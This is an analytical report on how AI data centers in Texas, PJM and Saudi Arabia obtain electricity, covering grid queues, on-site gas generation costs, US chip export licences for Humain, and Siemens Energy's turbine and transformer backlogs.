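On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center seeking a connection. ERCOT paused Batch Zero and also stopped approving data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more to energize, according to its August presentation to the state regulator (2026). The second pause matters more because it affected sites that were nearly finished. The first group of about 300 projects will not move forward until mid-December, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will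 Be Done in December*. In mid-August the results of the group study were still due by 9 April 2027, according to Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT*, but ERCOT did not yet know whether the audit would delay them.

So a developer in Texas, a state long known for quick approvals, could wait until spring just to learn how much power it may have and when, and the upgrades come after that.

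### Generating power on the site

A data center with its own gas-fired plant can skip most of this. How much time it saves depends on the building as well as the plant, since a generator that arrives in three months will often stand idle while builders finish the roof. If the on-site plant is ready when the building is, the saving is the grid wait minus Rabobank's 12 to 24 months of construction:

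Shortest: 36 − 24 = 12 months

Longest: 84 − 12 = 72 months

A developer therefore gains between one and six years. Large, efficient turbines may take too long to arrive, so developers in a hurry tend to use smaller turbines, piston engines or fuel cells.

#### How many spares?

The grid can cover for a power plant that breaks down because it has hundreds of others. An isolated data center has to buy its own spares. Suppose a site needs 100 MW, each generator works 95% of the time, and breakdowns are independent of each other. Four 25 MW turbines would be enough on paper, but all four would be working only 0.95⁴ = 81.5% of the time. With a fifth turbine, the site has full power when all five work or exactly one is out:

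0.95⁵ + 5 × 0.95⁴ × 0.05 = 97.7%

The same calculation for other combinations gives:

| Generators | Total capacity | Time with a full 100 MW | Hours short per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 turbines of 25 MW | 100 MW | 81.5% | About 1,620 |
| 5 turbines of 25 MW | 125 MW | 97.7% | About 200 |
| 6 turbines of 25 MW | 150 MW | 99.78% | About 20 |
| 7 turbines of 25 MW | 175 MW | 99.98% | About 2 |
| 14 engines of 10 MW | 140 MW | 99.96% | About 4 |

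The site needs 175 MW of turbines or 140 MW of engines to get down to a few hours a year. This is one reason developers like engines, even though a large site needs a lot of them. Backup diesel generators and batteries can cover some of the gaps, so a real site might manage with fewer spares. But the calculation leaves out the worst case, a gas pipeline failure. All the turbines or engines usually depend on the same pipeline, so having spares would not help.

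#### The cost

Suppose small turbines cost $2 million per megawatt installed, burn 9.5 million British thermal units of gas per megawatt-hour and pay $4 per million for it. These are round numbers, and prices vary a great deal. For the 100 MW site:

Building the plant: 175 MW × $2 million = $350 million

Fuel: 876,000 megawatt-hours × 9.5 × $4 = about $33 million a year

Paying for the plant at 10% of its cost a year adds $35 million, bringing the total to about $68 million a year before maintenance. Grid electricity would cost $70 million at the average American industrial price, so on-site power need not cost much more than the grid while gas stays cheap. If gas doubled to $8, the total would rise to about $100 million.

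The $350 million is also less than the $500 million or more that Carnegie expects a one-year delay to cost the owner. Buying the turbines would therefore be worthwhile even if the grid connection arrived after only a year and the owner then scrapped them. The owner could instead keep them as backup or sell them.

Fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction, without burning it. Rabobank puts their lead time at 90 days, which makes them the quickest choice for a building that is nearly ready, but they generally cost more. If they cost twice as much per megawatt, 140 MW would cost $560 million, about as much as a delay of just over a year. That price is still worth paying in Northern Virginia, but not where the grid connection is only a few months away.

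Owners who also want a grid connection face further charges. Large sites used to subtract their own generation from their demand when the grid operator calculated their transmission charges. In June FERC told grid operators to limit this practice, and National Law Review puts the threshold in PJM at 50 MW. FERC reasoned that these sites still rely on the grid for stability, even when they draw no power from it.

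#### Pollution permits

Burning gas produces nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. Under the Clean Air Act, a new simple-cycle plant that could emit 250 tons a year of a pollutant such as this needs a full federal permit, and regulators may take up to a year to decide on a complete application. Where the air is already poor, the limits are lower. A turbine without a catalyst might emit about 0.9 pounds per megawatt-hour:

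876,000 × 0.9 pounds = about 390 tons a year

A 100 MW site would therefore be over the limit. A catalyst that removes 90% of the nitrogen oxides would cut the site's emissions to about 40 tons and usually qualify it for a simpler state permit, though the catalyst adds cost and has its own delivery time. Fuel cells emit very little, so their permits are easier to get.

Some developers have started generating power on-site before getting a permit. xAI ran gas turbines at its Memphis data center before the county issued a permit for 15 of them in July 2025. It argued that temporary units did not need one, and the civil rights group NAACP threatened to sue. Part of the speed of American on-site power came from this reading of the law, which another developer could not safely rely on.

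#### How much is there?

Most figures for on-site power count planned projects. Rabobank's total of more than 130 GW of proposed energy projects is over four times the growth in data center demand that PJM expects by 2030. Much less is already running, though there is no reliable national total for it. On-site power is clearly a real option for individual campuses, but it is less clear that it can supply most of the industry, since every developer who chooses it is trying to buy the same equipment.

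### Buying a connection that already exists

Developers can also avoid the queue by taking over a site that already has a connection, such as a cryptocurrency mine, a closed factory or an old power station. The substation is there and the utility has done its studies, so the developer may only have to wait for the building. If a mine already uses 100 MW, a data center that needs 100 MW can avoid nearly all of the wait for grid power, but one that needs 300 MW has to get the other 200 MW through the usual process.

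The developer pays more for a site that already has a grid connection. At $500 million for each year of delay avoided, a connected 100 MW site could be worth several hundred million dollars more than an identical site without a substation, and mine owners know this. The developer needs no new pollution permit unless it adds generators.

Many Texas mines shut down when electricity is scarce and prices are high, and the local grid may depend on that. If an AI company wants to keep running through those hours, the utility may insist on a new study. The Texas pause is another limit, since it covered large mines as well as data centers.

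Old power stations are more complicated because their connections were designed to send power out, so the utility still has to check whether it can safely bring the same amount in. But a developer can build a new plant there to supply the data center. FERC's January 2026 order on replacement generation let PJM transfer a retiring plant's grid rights to its replacement, so the new plant does not have to start again at the back of the queue. Such sites are limited, and developers are taking the best ones first.

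### Accepting interruptions in return for earlier power

Utilities build grids for the few hours a year when demand is highest, so the grids have spare capacity most of the time. A data center that agrees to cut its demand during those few hours can, in principle, connect before the utility finishes upgrading the grid.

*Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), by Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University, estimates that the existing American power system could take on 76 GW of new large loads if they gave up 0.25% of their yearly electricity use. The true figure is probably lower, because the study covered whether there were enough power plants but not whether the lines could carry the power to a particular site. Even half of the 76 GW would cover all the data center growth that PJM expects by 2030.

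The sacrifice is small. On the forecast for Humain's Saudi data center, 100 MW brings in about $2 billion a year:

$2 billion × 0.25% = $5 million a year

The owner could lose that much every year for 50 years before the losses exceeded the $250 million cost of a six-month delay. The actual loss might be smaller, because a training run can pause and resume later. A service that answers users' questions can't pause as easily, but its owner can move some of the work to another site or run on batteries.

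A 400 MWh battery, which can supply 100 MW for four hours, would cost $100 million at $250 per kilowatt-hour and needs no air permit. But it would not last through a cold snap that strains the grid for two days. Diesel generators can run longer, but air permits usually limit them to emergencies and a set number of test hours, so a developer who wants to use them to cut its peak demand may need a different permit.

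#### Where developers can get this

The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid from North Dakota to Oklahoma, has gone furthest. In January 2026 FERC approved SPP's new process for studying large loads, with 90-day studies for those that bring generation with them. In June it approved a conditional service that supplies a large load whenever the grid has room, for up to seven years, while the customer arranges permanent supply. SPP may interrupt the service, and the customer must let SPP disconnect it remotely. SPP also charges a $100,000 study deposit, which FERC thinks will discourage speculative requests, though that seems optimistic when a successful request is worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

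PJM's new services are for data centers beside a power plant. Operators who eventually want a full grid supply can take an interim one while they wait for upgrades. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* explains that under the old rules they would probably have had to wait for every necessary upgrade first. Operators who don't plan to take a full supply can reserve a fixed amount of grid power for at least a year, or use whatever is available without a reservation.

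A 300 MW data center next to a 250 MW power plant could reserve only 50 MW from the grid, which would require far fewer upgrades than reserving 300 MW. But if the plant breaks down, the data center has to cut its demand by 250 MW almost at once, and PJM requires automatic controls to ensure this. Grid power without a reservation is cheaper because the customer pays nothing toward generating capacity. It is available only when the lines have room and there is no emergency, according to JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*.

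PJM also proposed a similar arrangement for data centers that have no power plant next door. They could have connected without bringing new supply if they agreed to accept power cuts before other customers. On 9 October, three days before Bruch's interview appeared, FERC rejected most of the plan. It said the plan intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory, as Howland reported in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (2026). The decision leaves the matter largely to the states.

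This is a good example of the lack of coordination Bruch described. Nearly everyone involved wants flexible data centers to connect sooner, but the operator that knows when the grid is short of power lacks clear authority to cut off another company's retail customer. Coordination is easier in Texas because most of its grid lies within one state and outside FERC's control. A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 6, requires new loads of 75 MW or more to accept power cuts in an emergency.

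### What the new rules have changed so far

In October 2025 the Department of Energy proposed that FERC standardize grid connections for loads above 20 MW and charge those loads for all the grid upgrades they cause. State regulators objected, and FERC adopted a narrower policy. Its six orders of June 2026 cover loads of 50 MW or more and leave the connections themselves to the states. They require the regional operators to justify their rules for transmission service or change them.

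Besides the 60-to-90-day study target, FERC wants developers to disclose duplicate requests. It would also have them commit to a minimum payment toward the grid and post security for it, so that others do not pay if the data center never opens. These commitments could shorten the queue more than faster studies do, because speculative projects would become expensive to keep in it. FERC also wants other regions to offer the kind of flexible services that SPP does. Savalia, an electrical engineer, argued in *What data center developers need to know about FERC’s large load directives* (2026) that customers ready to cut their demand will get power faster.

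The operators filed their answers on 16 November. PJM proposed to study large loads and power plants together in a one-year review, according to Howland's *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (2026). Studying them together makes sense because a plant built near a data center can reduce the upgrades both need. But a year is four to six times as long as FERC had in mind for a load study. FERC still has to rule on the proposals.

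| Change | Status in early December 2026 | Does it shorten waits yet? |
|---|---|---|
| SPP's 90-day studies and conditional service | Approved in January and June | Yes, for customers who accept the conditions |
| PJM's services for data centers beside power plants | FERC set the main terms in June and ordered further revisions | For a few sites at most |
| PJM's expedited track for power plants | In effect since July | Not until developers build the plants |
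| PJM's early connections for loads without new supply | FERC rejected most of the plan in October | No |
| PJM's one-year joint study | Proposed in November | No |
| FERC's 60-to-90-day study target | Operators have filed responses | No |
| Texas' group study | Paused since August, with results due in April 2027 | No, and the pause has lengthened some waits |

Most of the regulatory relief is therefore still only promised, and the part available today is in the Great Plains, not in Northern Virginia or most of Texas. On-site power and existing connections already save time in many more places. They also protect developers from some of the politics. ERCOT's pause stopped large data centers from drawing grid power, but a site that generates all its own electricity does not need ERCOT's permission to switch on.

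## The view that chips, customers and war limit Saudi Arabia more than electricity

A data center earns nothing until it has electricity, a finished building, chips and customers, so it starts work on the latest of four dates:

start date = the latest of (power, building, chips, customers)

Suppose a Saudi site gets power in June 2027 but its chips arrive in December. Getting the power six months earlier would gain the owner nothing. A similar site in Northern Virginia might have everything else ready by the end of 2027 but wait until 2030 for grid power. Getting power six months earlier there would be worth the full $250 million or so. Bruch could therefore be right about Saudi electricity even if AI computing starts late in Saudi Arabia.

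People who doubt that electricity is the main limit usually stress a single alternative, such as chips, customers or war, and hardly anyone combines them into one argument against Bruch. Mohammed Soliman comes closest to challenging him on chips, warning in the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) that "regulatory fog" between approval and delivery often delays large projects. MEED's *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026) describes a new policy risk to $153 billion of planned projects in the region.

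Others think electricity matters most. Nexithon Technologies argues that Saudi Arabia has plenty of chip announcements but "is short of power connections that arrive on time", and expects grid connections to replace chips as the bottleneck. The Together AI press release describes power as a central constraint on AI worldwide and as a Saudi advantage, which is close to Bruch's view.

### Chips need permission from Washington

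American companies design most of the best AI chips, and they need a US licence to export them to roughly 40 countries, according to the trade publication Capacity. Saudi Arabia is one of them. The seller applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, and states which chips it wants to send, how many, and who will use them. Other departments, including Defense and State, can object. The bureau may refuse the sale or approve it with conditions. The rule depends on where the chips are going, so an American company that wants to run its own chips in Riyadh needs a licence too.

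On 19 November 2025 the US Department of Commerce authorized Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, then among Nvidia's most advanced chips. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, received the same allowance. The approvals depend on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, and the bureau monitors whether the companies meet them.

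The department did not publish the requirements. Soliman wants it to publish them and to set a standard time between approval and delivery, so that chips arrive when the building is ready. He thinks public standards should cover site security, cybersecurity and the leakage of technology to restricted countries.

The main worry is leakage to China. Fortune (2025) reported that some national security experts were concerned about Saudi Arabia's agreements with China on transferring defense technology, and about Aramco's open discussion of using models from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek. Aramco has since acquired 49% of Humain, which could make later licences harder to get. But the department knew about the Chinese ties when it approved the first licence.

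#### How far 35,000 chips go

Soliman estimates that 1 GW of computing takes about 500,000 chips:

35,000 ÷ 500,000 = 0.07 GW, or 70 MW

With another 30% for cooling and other overheads, the site would need about 91 MW. A gas plant the size of Rumah 2 (1.8 GW) could supply nearly 20 such sites. To reach the national goal of 3 GW by 2030, Saudi data centers would need about 1.5 million chips, more than 40 times the allowance.

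Humain's announced projects also go well beyond it:

| Plan | Chips | Compared with 35,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia expansion, October 2026 | About 27,000 | 0.8 times |
| Together AI's allocation | 120,000 | 3.4 times |
| Amazon's "AI Zone" in Riyadh | Up to 150,000 | 4.3 times |
| Nvidia plan for Saudi Arabia and the United States | Up to 600,000 | 17 times |

Amazon (2025) announced the Riyadh plan at the same US-Saudi investment forum as the 600,000-chip plan. Humain expects the 600,000-chip plan to take three years, according to SpaceDaily. The plans may overlap, and chips installed in the United States need no export licence, so adding up the rows would overstate the shortfall.

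Even the smallest plan in the table may exceed the department's limit. In May 2025 Nvidia and Humain announced a first supercomputer with 18,000 chips. If the October expansion is in addition to those, the two would need 45,000 chips. The department set the limit in GB300 equivalents, so the total also depends on how it counts other chips. About 21,000 of the new chips will be Vera Rubins, the generation after Blackwell, and each is more powerful than a GB300. If the department counts each one as 1.4 GB300s or more, the expansion alone would use up the entire limit.

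Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, said in November 2025 that the company had received "the full export control approvals" for Nvidia's latest chips, according to Middle East AI News' *US approves up to 70,000 advanced AI chips for G42, HUMAIN*. His statement can only have been true of the chips Humain wanted at first. The US Commerce Department does not seem to have announced a larger Saudi allowance since.

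#### What has arrived

Humain received its first Nvidia shipment in late December 2025, according to Saudi Gazette's *HUMAIN receives first shipment of latest NVIDIA AI chips* (2025). The shipment came more than seven months after the companies announced their plans but about six weeks after the approval, so most of the wait was for permission rather than manufacturing.

Humain then took until September 2026 to launch its Nvidia cloud service, which had 1.1 MW in operation, as Ismail reported in *HUMAIN launches NVIDIA-powered AI Cloud in Saudi Arabia* (2026). At Humain's ratio of about 6,000 similar chips to 14 MW, that is around 470 chips, or just over 1% of the allowance. Humain may have many more in storage, being installed or working for a single customer. A late building or substation could explain such a small start, but a national shortage of electricity cannot, because 1.1 MW is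 about what 460 Saudi homes use.

Humain also buys from Nvidia's rivals. By the end of August 2026, AMD chips were serving its customers in Saudi Arabia, according to Fierce Network's *HUMAIN taps AMD, Cisco and Together AI*. The companies plan up to 250 MW more, starting in the second half of 2027. A second supplier protects Humain if Nvidia runs short of chips, but not if Washington refuses export licences, which AMD also needs.

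#### Could the rules change?

In March 2026 the Commerce Department drafted a rule that would have required American permission for nearly all AI chip exports to any country, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026). The department withdrew the draft about a week later, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). The rule might have helped Saudi buyers, who already need licences, by extending the same requirement to competing countries that don't need them.

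The chip limit could be lifted much faster than the power limit. The American government could raise Humain's chip allowance tenfold in a day, while a 1.8 GW gas plant would take far longer to build. A developer planning for 2030 therefore has good reason to secure electricity now and hope for licences later, but for a site due to open in 2027, the licence is the more pressing problem.

### Would an American tax reach the Gulf?

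On 20 November 2026 President Trump said that American companies could build data centers abroad, but he would put "a tremendous tax" on them if they did. He had not yet told his officials about the tax. His one example was a company that wanted to build in Finland (Stan, 2026, *Trump says he will tax US companies that build data centres abroad*), so he was not aiming at the Gulf in particular. The White House repeated the remarks in its summary of the press conference but published no policy that day.

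Congress holds the power to impose federal taxes. Bragg (2026), in *Trump floats major tax on U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas*, noted that Trump did not say whether he would seek its approval or use powers he already has. The threatened tax is also hard to reconcile with the Commerce Department's promise to keep supporting exports of American AI technology to Saudi Arabia. Bragg's colleague Ina Fried pointed out that American companies often need data centers abroad, because some countries require companies to process data locally and because distance slows the service.

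If the tax ever became law, who owed it would depend largely on how Congress defined "build". Amazon would be an obvious target if it paid for a data center in Riyadh. An American company that rented computing from Humain might not owe the tax, since Humain would own the building. Nebius, a Dutch cloud company that plans to use a Saudi site, would presumably owe nothing.

Trump gave no rate. Suppose it were 10% of revenue, and a 100 MW site earned $10 million per megawatt a year, near the low end of the contracts described earlier:

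100 MW × $10 million × 10% = $100 million a year

The tax would take two and a half years to cancel out the $250 million gain from getting power six months early. A customer who takes the threat at all seriously could reasonably ask for a shorter contract or an exit clause, which would leave Humain with more of the risk. But so far the tax has only been mentioned at a press conference, and it is much weaker evidence of a limit than the licence is.

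### Who has promised to pay?

A data center owner usually wants a take-or-pay contract, under which the customer pays for a fixed amount of computing for several years, even if it uses less. The owner can borrow against that contract. A framework agreement sets out what the two sides hope to do but usually obliges neither to buy or sell anything. If the customer withdraws, the owner is left with whatever it has already built.

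None of Humain's three main deals of late 2026 is publicly known to include a take-or-pay commitment.

#### Together AI

The largest is the 250 MW data center that Humain announced with Together AI in August. The companies called the deal a strategic partnership that would include building the site. They did not say who would pay for it, what chips it would use, when it would open or how much computing Together AI had to buy. The forecast $5 billion in yearly revenue is not guaranteed.

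Together AI probably cannot finance the project alone. Humain's loan for its first chips comes to nearly $12 million per megawatt. At that price:

250 MW × $11.7 million = about $2.9 billion

This is more than three times the $800 million that Together AI raised from investors in July 2026, so Humain and its lenders will probably carry much of the risk unless Together AI brings in customers with contracts of their own.

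Aramco's investment arm, Aramco Ventures, led that July fundraising round, according to Middle East AI News. Aramco has therefore invested in both the landlord and the tenant. This isn't improper, but it makes the deal weaker evidence that outsiders want Saudi computing. If demand falls short, Aramco could lose money on both investments.

Growing resistance to data centers at home is a plausible reason for American customers to come anyway. The Washington Examiner's *American AI startup to set up camp in Saudi Arabia* (2026) linked the deal to that resistance. Bragg cites a count by the election site Ballotpedia in which voters favored limits on data centers in 52 of 53 ballot measures.

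#### Nebius

On 22 October Nebius agreed to take up to 50 MW at a campus in Oxagon, an industrial city in the Neom development on the Red Sea coast. Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026) describes the agreement as preliminary, despite its headline. The campus would open in phases from late 2027 and eventually reach 360 MW. Humain is developing it with DataVolt, a data center company.

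Nebius would take half of the first 100 MW, according to Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus*. Even if Nebius signs a final contract for all of that half, the other half of the first phase will still need a customer. Until it signs, Humain and DataVolt carry the risk for all 100 MW.

Humain can limit its possible loss by building the data center's shell and power supply first and ordering chips only once a customer commits. The chips cost far more than the grid works, so waiting would avoid most of the loss. It would also delay the opening, because the chips would then have to be licensed, delivered and installed. Humain therefore has to choose between opening sooner and risking less money, even if electricity is available early.

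#### The Nvidia expansion

The expansion that Humain announced the same day is for up to 84 MW. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026), which relays a report by The National, describes a first phase of 14 MW of Blackwell chips, due to start in the last quarter of 2026, and a second of 70 MW of Vera Rubin chips in mid-2027. Humain's own cloud service would get 20 MW of the second phase. A summary line in The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) mentions 50 MW for an unnamed American customer. Both parts of the second phase still depend on final agreements.

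Much of this was not new. In September Humain had already planned to expand its cloud from 1.1 MW to 35.1 MW by 2027. If the first phase is for the cloud too, the figures match exactly:

1.1 + 14 + 20 = 35.1 MW

The new part is then the 50 MW for the American customer, and that part has no final contract.

| Deal | Capacity | Status | Who seems to carry the risk of low demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together AI | 250 MW | Announced, with no published purchase commitment | Probably Humain and its lenders; Aramco also has a stake in Together AI |
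| Nebius | Up to 50 MW | Preliminary framework | Humain and DataVolt, until Nebius signs a final contract |
| Nvidia expansion, first phase | 14 MW | Planned for late 2026 | Humain |
| Nvidia expansion, American customer | 50 MW | Subject to final agreements | Humain, until the customer signs |
| Nvidia expansion, Humain's cloud | 20 MW | Subject to final agreements | Humain |

These deals total 384 MW, about a fifth of the 1.9 GW that Humain wants by 2030. Other possible customers are at an earlier stage. Humain will host Reflection AI's models, but the two companies are only exploring a purchase of computing capacity, according to The Datatech Times' *HUMAIN and Reflection AI partner on Saudi sovereign deployment* (2026).

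Humain's best evidence of demand is that customers were using more than 90% of its Nvidia cloud in September. Middle East AI News also reports that every Humain cluster so far has opened with large customers already signed up. But the Nvidia cloud is only 1.1 MW, and one of its first users was the Saudi Ministry of Commerce. The government certainly has enough demand to fill a small cluster, but it is much less clear that it could use a gigawatt of capacity.

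State ownership lets Humain keep building without signed tenants, so weak demand might leave Saudi Arabia with data centers that open on time but sit empty. Bruch's claim would still hold because the electricity would be available, but taxpayers and Aramco's shareholders would pay for the unused buildings.

### What the Iran war changed

The war reduced the supply of Saudi gas and also raised the amount of spare capacity Gulf governments think they need. Siemens Energy executives told reporters in June 2026 that these governments had begun tenders for more power plants after attacks on the region's infrastructure (Reuters, *Iran War Adds to AI Boom as Demand for Gas Turbines Rises*). Karim Amin, who runs the company's gas business, said a 15% reserve was common in a "world where power plants were not targeted" but was no longer enough.

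#### Why 15% is too little

Planners set a reserve to cover ordinary breakdowns, which mostly happen one at a time. Four large plants are very unlikely to break down by chance in the same week, but an enemy can attack four in one night. Damage from an attack also takes longer to repair. Engineers may fix a worn part in days, but a destroyed turbine or transformer has to be replaced, and every manufacturer has a long list of orders.

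Rough Saudi figures show the difference. Take a summer peak of 77 GW, suppose that 5% of the capacity is out of service anyway, and count how many 1.8 GW plants the country could then lose without cutting anyone off:

| Reserve above peak | Capacity | Left over after breakdowns | Plants it could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12%, the estimate for 2025 | 86 GW | 4.7 GW | 2 |
| 15% | 88.6 GW | 7.1 GW | 3 |
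| 25% | 96.3 GW | 14.4 GW | 8 |

The table assumes that the power lines survive. An attack on a few large substations could cut off more customers than the loss of a plant would, and extra plants would not help much.

Raising the reserve from 15% to 25% would take 7.7 GW of new plants. At the price of Rumah 2 and Nairyah 2, $4 billion for 3.6 GW, they would cost about $8.6 billion. The capacity is a bigger problem than the price, because 7.7 GW is more than the 2.5 to 5 GW that Al-Kinani expects all Saudi data centers to need by 2030. If the government builds this larger reserve for protection, it will compete with data centers for turbines. Karim Amin said that demand for larger reserves had already raised turbine prices.

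A larger reserve would mean more turbine orders for Siemens Energy, but its CEO's reasoning is still sound. Governments could also protect themselves with air defenses, spare transformers or stronger grid links to neighboring countries, none of which require gas turbines.

If an attack left the country short of power in August, the government would have to decide whom to cut off. A data center is easy to disconnect and usually has backup generators, so it might well be among the first to lose power. Customers who want a steady supply have reason to check whether their contracts allow such cuts.

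#### Getting around the Strait of Hormuz

Ships can reach Dammam and the other ports on the Saudi Gulf coast only through the Strait of Hormuz. Siemens Energy used trucks where it could not ship equipment in the region. Karim Amin said this added time and cost but "did not stop the business". He gave no figure for the delay.

For Saudi Arabia it is probably short, since the country also has ports on the Red Sea. A ship from Europe can reach Jeddah through the Suez Canal without going near Hormuz. From there the road to Dammam is about 1,350 km. A truck with a very heavy load might cover 150 km a day:

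1,350 ÷ 150 = 9 days

Even if delays with permits and cranes tripled that to about four weeks, it would add only around 3% to the 31 months planned for building the Rabigh 2 expansion. Rabigh and Oxagon are on the Red Sea, so their equipment would not need the detour. Chips are light enough to come by air. Kuwait, Qatar and Bahrain have no coast outside the Gulf, so rerouting would be much harder for them.

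In November Hussein Shoukry, the company's Middle East director, said that the crisis had not delayed any projects, as Salman reported in *Siemens Energy* (2026). His statement fits the estimate above, but a supplier has an interest in reassuring its customers and may not count a late delivery as a project delay. Salman also writes that the regional tensions are continuing and could still delay projects.

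#### The risk to the data center itself

A customer also has to consider the chance of an attack on the data center. At the price in Humain's loan, a 100 MW site would hold about $1.2 billion of chips. If there were a 2% chance each year of losing them all, the expected loss would be:

$1.2 billion × 2% = $24 million a year

That nearly cancels the $28 million a year that such a site might save under the old Saudi industrial tariff. Over five years the expected loss would be $120 million, about half the value of getting power six months earlier. The 2% is only an illustration, and nobody can estimate the true figure with much confidence. The calculation also leaves out the building, lost revenue and any injuries to staff.

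Insurers and lenders may be more cautious than the average risk suggests, because a single attack could destroy the whole investment. Customers can spread the risk by running the same service in several countries and moving the work if one site fails. That suits a company like Together AI, which has users all over the world, but a Saudi ministry that has to keep its data in the kingdom would need a second Saudi site with its own chips and grid connection.

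## Who gets turbines and transformers first, and what Siemens Energy gains

Saudi planners need much of the same equipment as American developers who want to avoid the grid. Siemens Energy, the American company GE Vernova and Japan's Mitsubishi Heavy Industries make most of the world's large gas turbines, so Saudi and American buyers wait for production slots at the same factories. If those slots always went to the highest bidder, good planning in Riyadh would matter much less than Bruch suggests.

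### From reservation to delivery

A buyer who isn't ready to order a turbine can pay to reserve a place in the manufacturer's production schedule, then arrange loans and permits and settle the plant's design. Once the buyer signs a firm order, the turbine joins the backlog, and the manufacturer orders the parts, assembles and tests the machine, and ships it. Siemens Energy aims to turn reservations into firm orders within 6 to 12 months on average, according to S&P Global's *Siemens Energy lifts global gas turbine outlook on data center demand* (2026). The company benefits from this delay because prices are rising and a reservation may secure a date without securing today's price.

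Some reservations will never become orders. Companies bidding for a Saudi power plant need to find out when they could get turbines before they know whether they have won. If two bidders each reserve turbines for the same plant, that plant's demand appears twice in the schedule. American developers who apply to several utilities for one data center create the same problem in grid queues.

Siemens Energy had a gas turbine backlog of about 60 GW at the end of March 2026. It expected orders and reservations together to reach 90 to 100 GW by the end of September, when its fiscal year ends. Firm orders were still growing, so reservations would probably make up no more than 40% of that total.

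In June the company described itself as "booked out" until fiscal 2028, which begins in October 2027, and said places for 2029 and 2030 were filling very quickly. In October Bruch said turbine sales extended to 2032, as Al-Eqtisadiah reported. Both statements can be true if some buyers have chosen late delivery dates while earlier places are still open. Suppose that the factories make 20 GW of turbines a year:

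95 GW ÷ 20 GW a year = 4.75 years

At that rate the company would work through all its orders and reservations by mid-2031, or in the summer of 2030 at 25 GW a year. A schedule that runs to 2032 therefore probably still has gaps.

This makes Bruch's answer about Saudi Arabia more believable. Asked whether his company could offer the kingdom production slots before 2030, he said yes, depending on the class and size of turbine, the available parts and what suppliers could commit to. He added that the company could free up slots by shifting production between classes and sizes. A buyer who accepts two medium turbines instead of one large one might therefore get power sooner but burn somewhat more gas. Many customers would accept that. Tobias Hang, the company's head of investor relations, said in June that speed was "currently more critical than efficiency".

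### Why the factories can't speed up

Bruch said the main challenge was to deliver on time with every component in place, and he named blades and vanes in particular. The vanes stand still and direct hot gas onto the blades, which spin and turn the shaft. In the hottest part of a large turbine, the gas is hotter than the metal's melting point, so the blades need a ceramic coating and tiny internal channels that carry cooling air. Only a few foundries can cast them well, and those foundries also serve jet engine makers. Existing turbines need replacement blades too, so every new power plant adds to demand for years.

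A manufacturer can't ship a turbine that is missing one row of blades. If a turbine needs 20 critical deliveries and each has a 98% chance of arriving on time, the chance that all of them do is:

0.98²⁰ = 67%

One machine in three would be late, even though every supplier looked reliable. Adding an assembly hall would not help much with this.

In June Bruch told reporters that Siemens Energy planned to raise its output steadily until 2030 but had reached its limit in the short term. "We've already done everything we can," he said, according to Reuters. Its rivals are also expanding, but Hang called the market "supply-constrained rather than demand-constrained". The company now expects the world to add 110 to 120 GW of gas turbines a year, up from its earlier forecast of 90 to 100 GW. It attributes 70 to 80 GW of that to ordinary demand, such as replacing coal plants, and much of the rest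 to data centers.

Money is not limiting Siemens Energy's expansion. The company made a record profit of €4.1 billion in the year to September 2026, according to LKZ's *4,1 Milliarden Euro* (2026). Windkraft-Journal's *Alle Finanzziele erreicht* (2026) reported that its profit margin before special items more than doubled to 12.4% and its free cash flow before tax nearly doubled to €8.8 billion. The company also plans to buy back up to €9 billion more of its own shares, compared with the €6 billion it is investing in expansion.

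That money isn't going into factories partly because the foundries would have to expand too. Manufacturers also remember the American gas plant boom of around 2000, which collapsed and left them with too much capacity. A turbine factory takes many years to pay for itself, and nobody knows whether data centers will still be buying at this rate in 2035.

Meanwhile the wait is getting longer. From April to June 2026 the company took €17.9 billion of new orders and had €11.4 billion of revenue, according to tED Magazine's *Siemens Energy Achieves Record Orders, Revenue, Profitability* (2026). For every €100 of work it completed, it took on €157 more. Its total backlog reached €162 billion:

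€162 billion ÷ (4 × €11.4 billion) = 3.6 years of revenue

This includes wind turbines, grid equipment and maintenance contracts that run for decades, so it does not give the wait for a gas turbine.

### Would a rival deliver sooner?

GE Vernova told investors in December 2025 that it expected to end the year with about 80 GW of turbine orders and reservations, stretching into 2029. Mitsubishi Heavy decided in 2025 to double its turbine production capacity within about two years, which should help buyers late in the decade more than those who want power in 2027. Data centers have kept ordering since then, and in August 2026 Oman Observer reported that they were the main driver of GE Vernova's latest quarterly results.

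The comparison is rough because a date in an investor presentation is not an offer to a particular customer. Rabobank's range of three to seven years for heavy-duty turbines is a better guide to the wait. With waits that long, a rival is unlikely to have turbines to spare.

### Transformers may be the longer wait

A data center doesn't need a new power plant if the grid has spare capacity, but it still needs transformers. Tim Holt, a member of Siemens Energy's board, said in November 2026 that large power transformers took up to four years to deliver and were the most sought-after product in the energy business, according to trend. Manufacturers design many of them for a single site. Workers wind the copper coils largely by hand, then dry the insulation and test the finished machine at high voltage.

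A four-year wait for a transformer is longer than it takes to build some power plants. The Rabigh 2 expansion is due to open 31 months after its construction contract, so a transformer ordered at the time of the contract with a four-year delivery time would arrive 17 months after the plant was due to open. Someone therefore has to order transformers before the project is certain. A utility that is always building can do this more safely than a developer with one site, because if one substation is late, the utility can use the transformer at another.

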